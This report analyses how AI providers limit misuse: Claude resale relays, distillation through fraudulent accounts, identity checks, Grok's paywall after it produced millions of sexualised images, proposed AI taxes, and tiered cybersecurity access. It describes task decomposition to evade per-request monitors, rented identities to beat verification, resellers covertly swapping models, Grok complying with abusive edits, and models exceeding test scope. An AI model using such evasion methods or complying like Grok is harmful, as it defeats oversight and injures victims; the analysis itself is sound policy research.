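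Operators can sell so cheaply partly because AI companies charge different customers different prices for the same model. Operators collect free credits for new customers, take discounts meant for students or companies, and split flat-rate subscriptions among several buyers. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy at the price per token. An operator who uses all of it pays 10 cents for each dollar's worth and can sell it for 14 cents. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards and cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian says their share is hard to verify. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a separate investigation that found similar sources of supply.

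An operator can also give buyers less than they paid for. Buyers see only the answer, so the operator can send a request to a cheaper model and say the answer came from the expensive one, or charge for more tokens than the job needed.

The last source of income is the buyers' data. Every request and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of a strong model solving real programming problems are good material for training another model. Several Chinese developers say that the cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from these records. Qian calls this unverified, because nobody has established whether operators systematically sell the records, or to whom. She did find collections of Claude's reasoning circulating online with no clear source.

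Few people handle every part of the business. Some supply accounts, phone numbers or identities, some run the proxies, and others buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. When Anthropic bans an operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

Customer counts for resale services are rare. In July 2026 the identity-software company Okta found two English-language services that had accidentally exposed theirs. One had 881 users, 872 of them counted as active, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. The other had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta sells tools against fake sign-ups, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but these numbers are small. Okta says the Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger, so the two counts can't be scaled up to the whole market.

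Okta's findings suggest that both services obtained Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, using free credits that those companies give to new customers or startups. A check that Anthropic applies only to its own accounts would not stop this, just as Sweden's tax on Swedish brokers did not stop trading in London. Smaller free credits would raise these operators' costs without requiring anyone to show a passport, but honest startups would also receive less.

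### What the buyers get

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested whether resellers deliver the models they advertise. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 that had public code. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial service. The team then searched public code for these services and identified 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

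The team tested three popular services in depth between September and December 2025. It requested the same eight models from each service and from the official providers, sent identical questions, and repeated every test three times. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, not Anthropic. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

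That is the worst result in the audit. The table shows the average loss of accuracy at each service, in percentage points, and the number of models that failed an identity test.

| Service | Loss in maths and science | Loss in medicine and law | Models that failed the identity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.8 | 17.0 | 5 of 8 |
| Second | 2.6 | 15.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Third | 6.5 | 14.8 | 4 of 8 |

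Gemini-2.5-flash accounts for nearly all of the loss in medicine and law. It lost about 47 points on the medical questions and 41 on the legal ones. Because the tests covered only three models, that alone lowers the average by nearly 15 points.

The researchers tested each model's identity by sending it a set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers most resembled a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with models whose identity the team knew, the test was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged honest sellers 3% of the time, so false alarms should account for about one of the 11 cases at most. Some individual matches still look doubtful. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet its score on a hard maths competition was only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5's official score.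 A model that small should have done far worse, so either the test misidentified the model or the services sent only some of the requests to GLM-4-9B.

The identity test recognized Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three services, so its poor results have a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but could not prove, that the sellers saved money by switching off or reducing the reasoning the model does before it answers.

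Paying more may not protect buyers. Price did not predict accuracy in the audit, although with only 24 cases it could have detected only a strong link. Some sellers charged the official price or more, and one charged seven times the official price for one model, so not all sellers offer the discounts that Qian describes.

Resold models are also less reliable for people who want to misuse them. When the researchers tried to get around Gemini-2.5-flash's refusals, the resold versions gave less harmful answers than the official one. In one set of attempts, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Resold GPT-5-mini sometimes gave more harmful answers than the official version, but the scores were so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. By the break-even rule from the first section, this unreliability reduces the harm done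 when misusers move to resellers.

Misuse is easier to catch when it goes through a resale proxy than through a channel with no monitoring. If the proxy forwards a request to the real Claude, the model can still refuse it and Anthropic's software can still flag it. But Anthropic no longer knows who made the request, and if it closes the account, the proxy can send the same person's next request through another one.

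Suppose Anthropic catches 90% of misuse when it can follow each person and 70% when it sees only separate requests, as it does with proxies. If Claude is equally useful through a proxy, harm rises only if more than a third of the misusers who leave carry on that way. For an equally useful but unmonitored channel, the threshold is 10%. If the resold model is only half as useful, the threshold for proxies rises to two thirds. If the proxy has secretly replaced Claude with an open-weight model, Anthropic can't see the misuse, but the misuser probably gets a weaker model.

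### False accounts and distillation

In February 2026, two months before the selfie checks began, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account.

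| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |

Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests. It has published its conclusions but not the underlying records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

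The developers bought access from commercial proxies, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to spot. Ordinary Chinese programmers who can't buy Claude officially therefore help to hide the companies that Anthropic most wants to keep out. If stricter checks push more ordinary customers to the proxies, those companies will be even harder to detect.

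Restricting access to a model can also lead developers to distill a substitute from it. Anthropic says that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that the risk is greater when the developer releases the weights. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because the companies that distill Claude compete with it. It responded by building software to recognize distillation and by tightening verification for education, startup and security research accounts, the types fraudsters used most.

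### What verification adds to monitoring

The strongest argument for identity checks is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Someone can split a harmful project into smaller questions that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model broke the questions into parts and combined Claude's answers, the figure rose to 46%.

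They then tried to detect the people behind such requests. Their monitor kept the most suspicious requests from each user's history and judged them together. They measured how often it would rate a random misuser as more suspicious than a random harmless user, where guessing would score 50%. Following users raised this score from 71% to 86% when a large model did the judging, but only from 76% to 79% with a smaller model. The monitor raised more false alarms when harmful requests were only a small part of a misuser's history.

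All of this assumes that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. A misuser who keeps opening new accounts gets a clean history each time. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that providers consider making throwaway identities harder to get, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. They cite a hacking campaign whose operators split their work into innocent-looking pieces, and which Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved.

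Verification also makes a ban harder to evade. A banned user who could otherwise return with little more than a new email address and phone number now needs another person's documents and often another person's face. Qian mentions that sellers have offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, made for the digital-identity project Worldcoin, for less than $30. Hiring someone who can pass a passport check probably costs more.

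If an account delivers $1,000 worth of use at official prices before Anthropic closes it, a $30 identity adds 3 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth, which would raise the resale price from 14 cents to 17. If Anthropic closes the account after $100 of use, the identity adds 30 cents and the price rises to 44 cents, still less than half the official price. Resold access would cost at least as much as official access only if Anthropic closed accounts within about $35 of use.

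An identity check does little to hinder resellers unless the provider also finds and closes their accounts quickly. A determined misuser who needs only a few answers could afford even the highest of these prices. The check would hinder that person mainly by removing their anonymity, and a rented identity restores most of it.

### Whether the checks have reduced abuse

Neither company seems to have published figures on abuse before and after it introduced the checks. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market-research firm Forrester expects benefits including fewer attacks and easier tracking of users. It also expects some users to leave for providers that don't check or to run models on their own machines, but it did not measure the benefits or the departures.

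Resale prices give a rough indication of the checks' effect, because resold access should have become more expensive if the checks had made accounts much harder to obtain. Qian was still reporting discounts of 70% to 90% in May 2026, a month after the selfie checks began, and Okta found similar discounts in July. The discounts were for different services, and nobody has published a continuous record of prices, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. The checks were also selective, and Qian writes that she can still use Claude from mainland China without verifying her identity.

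There are weak signs that the checks stop some people. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (November 2026) relayed a Telegram channel's report that sellers in Russia were verifying Claude accounts with documents of citizens of other former Soviet states. If the report is right, some users could not pass the check on their own and were willing to pay for help, so for them the check worked as a fee that went to the seller.

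Even a large drop in recorded abuse would be hard to interpret without data on the proxies' traffic, which their operators have no reason to share.

### Costs to honest users

Honest customers give up privacy to pass a check. Anthropic can require a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. It says that Persona holds the images, that it does not train its models on them, and that its partners may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. In June 2026, Anthropic's help page listed Persona as the only partner with access, but by August the company referred to several "fraud prevention partners". If the data leaks, users can't change their faces as they could a password.

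The checks also exclude people. Neither company accepts digital IDs. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a failed verification and that it will not explain a decision further. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained of passing the check in August 2025 and still being refused access. This is a single complaint, but it describes an honest user who had to look for alternatives from competitors.

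Many Russian users lost access to Claude in the autumn of 2026. From 1 October, people in Russia reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so these users were probably breaking its terms. Other cases are harder to explain that way. A paying subscriber with Russian citizenship who lives in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, lost the account immediately after submitting a Russian passport, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) gathered other complaints from people who had verified with Russian documents.

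Nobody has shown that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens as such. Some Chinese passport holders also lost their accounts after verification while others kept them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Users who can't tell whether an honest answer will end their subscription have a reason to use a reseller, even if they meet all of Anthropic's conditions.

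Some of the people harmed never use Claude. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass identity checks on behalf of strangers. Fraudsters can later use the same documents and face scans to open bank accounts, and the person who sold them for a small fee may be held responsible for the fraud.

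## Grok's paywall and proposals to tax AI use

In January 2026 the social network X started charging for a feature of Grok that people were using to abuse others. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the company that owns X. The fee was a lower barrier than a passport check, because anyone with a bank card could pay it.

X users can mention Grok in a public reply, and Grok answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI let it edit images this way. Users began replying to other people's photos with requests to undress the people shown or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that an abuser used to need a special tool, a photo of the victim and somewhere to publish the picture, but on X needed only to post a single reply.

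### How many images Grok made

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images on Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest had risen sharply after Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, estimated that about 65%, or three million, were sexualised, partly because it also counted images of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images.

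*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites a third, lower count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, or 85% of everything Grok posted. That implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, less than half the 490,000 in the New York Times count. Either the volume varied a lot from day to day or one of the methods was wrong. Oh's figure is still far above the average of 79 an hour she found at the five other leading sites for such images.

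### What the paywall covered

On 9 January (8 January in some American reports), Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The feature had been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Subscriptions started at $8 a month.

The charge applied only to Grok's public replies. NBC News found the same day that the Grok tab inside X and the separate Grok app still edited photos of real people for free to show them in swimsuits and underwear. Kotaku reported that X's "Edit image" button was also still free. A user who hit the paywall could therefore get the same kind of picture from the same company without paying, although Grok would no longer post it under the victim's photo.

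The number of images in Grok's public replies fell sharply after the paywall. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European research group AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The real drop was probably somewhat smaller, because some people will have subscribed. Paul Bouchaud, the group's lead researcher, saw the same prompts producing the same outcomes, "just fewer than before", according to The Daily Dot.

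### The charge and the content block

On 14 January X announced a second restriction, which would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to both paying and non-paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Gizmodo thought it also covered the Grok tabs on X. The restriction did not cover Grok's own app or website.

The two measures came only five days apart, so their effects are hard to separate. NBC's check on 9 January is the best evidence of the first one's effect. The free Grok tab kept producing sexualised images while the public replies largely stopped doing so, so the drop came from something X had done to the replies, not from a change to the whole model or a loss of interest among users. But NBC also found that the replies had largely stopped sexualising identifiable people, which a charge alone would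 not have achieved if subscribers had been making a fifth of the images. X may have added a partial filter on the same day.

The share of images that are sexualised is a second clue. A charge reduces the number of images, but it shouldn't change the proportion showing people in bikinis unless subscribers ask for different things. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of images at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. A filter seems to have caused that drop, perhaps one that X switched on shortly before announcing it. So the charge probably explains most of the early fall in the number of images, and the filter most of the fall in the sexualised share.

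After both measures were in force, Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They examined the 50,041 that included a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. This rate can't be compared with the earlier 53%, which counted anyone in minimal attire, and the researchers had no data from before the restrictions.

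The remaining abuse also suggests that users found substitutes for the images X had blocked. Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Users asked for swimwear in only 5% of the abusive conversations in the later sample. In more than half, they asked for another sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, or for a bikini as one of several edits. Swedish bond traders had similarly moved to contracts that the tax did not cover.

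Nobody has published figures on how many users moved to Grok's app and website. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found content there, including full nudity and sexual acts, that was far more explicit than anything in the public replies. The app and website were outside the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms such as X to reduce the risks they create.

Before the block, Grok refused few requests on either route, so the catch rates in the break-even rule roughly cancel. The break-even point then depends on how harmful a private image is compared with a public one. If a private image does half the harm because fewer people see it, the paywall could not have increased total harm even if everyone had switched to the private route. If it does twice the harm because it is more explicit and the user shares it anyway, the paywall increased total harm once more than half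 of the images moved there.

### What regulators and victims thought

Malay Mail (2026) reported that the British prime minister's office called the paywall "not a solution" and said it had only turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. An EU spokesman said it made no difference whether the user had paid, because platforms should design their systems so that they can't generate such images. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, called the change "the monetisation of abuse", but accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace.

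Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Those users were already paying, so the charge did not affect them.

Governments then acted against the images whether or not the users who made them had paid. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation the same day. The European Commission opened an inquiry later that month, and an official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

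The critics had a good case here, because few people have a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photo. A provider can refuse such requests and lose almost nothing. A charge makes more sense where legitimate and harmful requests look the same, so that refusing would block both.

### When a price deters

A misuser has a reason to continue as long as a success is worth more than it costs to obtain. Suppose each query costs *c*, a fraction *p* of queries succeeds, and the user has to pay a one-off cost *F* for an account that lasts for *n* queries. On average, a success then costs

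(*F* / *n* + *c*) / *p*

A scammer who used Claude Fable 5.2 to write personalised messages would pay 1.6 cents at the list price for a message with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. If one message in 10,000 earns $100, each success costs $160, not counting the account, and the scam loses money. But a success costs $16 with a model at a tenth of the price, and about $22 with Claude from a discount reseller. The official price therefore stops this scammer only if every model good enough for the job is also expensive, or if the cheaper ones refuse to write the messages.

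A hacker can afford much more. An attack might need 100,000 requests at 16 cents each, or $16,000, and have an even chance of a break-in worth $50,000. Each success would cost $32,000 on average, so the price would have to rise by more than 56% before the attack lost money. A security company running the same searches to fix the flaws would pay the same increase, and might well stop first.

Money is a poor measure of what some successful misuse is worth to the person doing it. Someone who makes a bikini picture of a stranger as a joke will probably not pay $8 for it, but someone obsessed with a former partner might pay many times that. The later Grok sample is consistent with this. Its 1,526 abusive conversations came from 839 users, and 170 of those users accounted for 56% of the cases. Without earlier data, the sample can't show that the charge was the reason for this concentration.

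### One-off costs and costs per use

A $30 verified account that lasts for 10,000 queries adds 0.3 cents to the cost of each query. The table compares that one-off cost with a fee of 1 cent per query.

| Queries | One-off cost of $30, per query | One-off cost, total | Fee of 1 cent, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.00 | $30 | $0.10 |
| 3,000 | 1 cent | $30 | $30 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 cents | $30 | $100 |
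| 1,000,000 | 0.003 cents | $30 | $10,000 |

The one-off cost is the higher barrier up to 3,000 queries, after which the fee is higher. A provider should therefore charge for entry if it wants to stop people who try something harmful on a whim, and for use if it is worried about scams sent by the million. Closing abusive accounts quickly makes a one-off cost more like a fee, as it does for resellers who have to keep buying new identities.

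A flat monthly subscription works like a one-off cost repeated each month, so heavier users pay less per case. The nine most active users in the Grok sample accounted for about 310 cases, an average of 34 each. The sample covers 37 days, so each would have made at most two payments of $8, or less than 50 cents per case. Counting the cases that the sample missed would lower that figure further. X's charge was therefore the weakest deterrent for the people who abused the feature most.

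Payment also leaves a record, which in theory makes a subscriber with a card on file easier for X to identify than someone with only a username. This could deter abuse more than the fee does. An abuser who saw a 1-in-1,000 chance of a punishment they would pay $50,000 to avoid would face an expected cost of $50 per offence, six times the monthly fee. The chance may be much smaller in practice. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that it is easy to give false details and use temporary payment methods, and Refuge points to very low conviction rates for intimate image abuse. St. Clair objected that tracing leaves the work to victims and the police, after the image has spread.

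### A tax on tokens

A government could raise the price of AI for everyone by taxing it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a provider sells. Their reasons are economic and unrelated to misuse. They worry that AI will replace workers, whose wages governments tax for much of their revenue, and that living standards will fall while the gains go to a few rich countries.

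A 10% tax, for example, would add 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. It would apply to final consumers, and a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Cloud companies, which run the models, would count the tokens and report the tax due. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a provider could not escape it by moving its data centres. This is closer to British stamp duty, which applies to British shares wherever they are traded, than to Sweden's tax on local brokers.

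Irwin and colleagues take avoidance seriously, but mostly avoidance by companies. A provider could report fewer tokens than it sold, secretly use a cheaper model, or hide the tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They propose three checks, to be tried in order:

- The cloud company tests the reported counts from outside, without seeing how the model works.
- If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on typical use of that type of model, much as Norway does with oil companies.
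- As a last resort, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

They concede that nobody has yet made the first two work. Companies that run open-source models on their own machines are a separate problem, because no cloud company is involved that could count their use. The proposed remedies are an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. When a company moves to its own machines, tax collectors lose revenue. If a misuser moves, the provider can also no longer monitor what they do.

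A tax on this scale would do little against misuse. It would raise the cheap-model scammer's cost per success from $16 to $17.60, still far below the $100 that a success earns. A misuser who signed up as a business might not owe the tax. Raising money also conflicts with deterring misuse, because a tax raises money only if people keep doing what it taxes. A tax high enough to drive scammers away would collect little from them and a lot from honest users.

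Other objections are economic. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes and that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. They suggest exempting smaller firms, phasing in the tax and having groups of countries adopt it together.

### A tax on each call

Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each call to a language model to discourage people from running models in a loop without supervision, and compared it to Tobin's tax on currency trades. With a tax of 1 cent, someone who sends 50 messages a day would pay 50 cents a day, while a program that makes 100,000 calls a day would pay $1,000. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a critical reply from the time of GPT-4, quotes the proposal.

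The main objection to a charge of 1 cent per call is that users would make fewer, larger calls. Somebody with 100 questions could put them all into one call and pay 1 cent instead of a dollar. Providers could also run the whole loop inside a single call, and models that reason at length before answering already do something similar. Canadian traders couldn't avoid the fee on order messages this way, because they had to send a new message every time they changed an offer.

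The tax would also favour the strongest models. A call to a small model that is worth half a cent to the user would no longer be worthwhile, while a call to a powerful model that is worth a dollar would hardly be affected. A tax motivated by fear of powerful AI would therefore push the safer alternative out of use. The reply instead argues for a tax on training that rises faster than model size, and for making any tax on use proportional to computing. It also questions whether anyone could collect a tax on calls to a model running on a student's own computer.

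Larger calls might make misuse easier for a monitor to recognise, a benefit the reply does not mention. Experiments by Brown and colleagues showed how a misuser can split a harmful project into small questions that each look innocent. A charge per call gives that person a reason to recombine them. But 50 questions at 1 cent each cost only 50 cents, so the tax would have to be far higher to change how anyone with a serious plan worked.

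## Access tiers for cybersecurity work

A tax on tokens raises the price equally for a security company and the hackers it defends against. For cybersecurity, AI companies have mostly chosen instead to block risky requests by default and lift the block for people who can show who they are and what they do for a living.

Cyber defence and attack both start with finding a flaw in a program and working out whether it is dangerous. A defender then writes a patch, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders write exploits too, because running one against the patched program is a good way to check the patch. An AI provider that sees only the request often can't tell whether it came from a defender or an attacker.

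OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. For a vetted user, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. If that user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds a tool to do it.

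### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40, and Anthropic soon gave a figure of about 50. In June it added about 150 more.

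Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 conceded that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked security work an attacker could also use, while keeping Mythos 5 restricted.

In August, Anthropic began letting companies scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers can't give Mythos their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model, and that someone who receives only a patch can do much less harm.

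Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use those models to review code or patch known problems. Security professionals who needed direct access could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which had one tier and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos and split the programme into three tiers.

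### What each tier requires

The tiers differ mainly in how much attacking they allow. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, investigating break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Authorised mock attacks on systems such as power grids |
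| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants must provide evidence that is harder to produce at each step. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that its staff use two-factor login and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days.

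Red Team applicants also have to run background checks and use devices the organisation controls. A security-testing firm has to show one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a published flaw. A small firm without one instead needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. In-house red teams have to show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

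An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is allowed to test critical systems and must explain what Red Team Access doesn't let it do. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without applying again.

Some uses stay banned in every tier, including destroying data on a large scale, flooding a service with traffic until it fails, causing physical damage, extorting people and interfering in elections. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose.

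By default, Anthropic stores the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. Organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos keep it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters. This can also affect a tester's clients, because the tester's requests may describe flaws that the clients haven't fixed yet.

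Several rules make access harder to resell. A firm that wants to use its tier to serve customers needs separate approval, and those customers may not give the model their own instructions. If an API customer exceeds the user limit of one of the upper tiers, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Defense Access is the weakest point. It has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plans it covers everyone in the organisation. Resellers in China and Russia already help strangers pass the kind of identity check it uses for individuals. An impostor would also need a believable description of a security job, but a chatbot can write one.

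### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

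In August OpenAI reorganised its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives vetted users the general-purpose model without the software that screens security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work. Approved individuals can apply for either, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to its lowest tier. OpenAI checks identity, monitors use and asks for legal assurances, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware key. It has published much less than Anthropic about the evidence it accepts, so it is hard to tell whose vetting is stricter.

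OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier restricted model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

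OpenAI removes the screening software for Blue users, but they gain almost nothing on these requests because it also trained the model itself to refuse. OpenAI chose the requests to be difficult cases, so the 2% doesn't mean that Blue users can't do ordinary defensive work. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for its most trusted users, refused more than two in five of these requests. OpenAI cites security researchers' complaints as a reason for the new model.

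Vetting users does not stop a model from going further than the user asked, for example by attacking a system outside the agreed test. OpenAI lists both this and misuse as risks of reduced safeguards, and advises customers to run the models in isolated environments. It trained its newest restricted model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to stay within the scope that researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers could use the model when OpenAI introduced it in November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

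### What the tiers cost defenders

Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic warns that people approved for its programme may still meet refusals for permitted work. It also says that high demand is pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target, a long wait for a team that has just found an intruder. Qualifying applicants can use the lower tier while they wait.

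Some defenders can't get access however good their work is. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access without an organisation. Anthropic also considers the country an applicant operates in, including the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

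Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it has turned down, or whether it has caught anyone misusing a tier. The lack of reported misuse could mean that the vetting works, that the monitoring misses cases, or that the companies don't disclose them.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 10 are criminals and the rest are defenders. If reviewers stop 9 of the criminals but wrongly refuse 5% of the defenders, they refuse about 500 defenders, or about 55 for every criminal they stop. The screening is still worthwhile if a criminal with the tool would do more damage than 55 defenders with it would prevent. That is plausible for a model that can break into banks, but less plausible for one that explains malware. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so some of the refused defenders would eventually get in, and some of the criminals might too.

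### Many flaws found, few confirmed fixes

By late May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

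Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap between findings and fixes has grown since. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in September. Anthropic had reported about 2,300 that maintainers had not rejected, and 202 of these were fixed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by November there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

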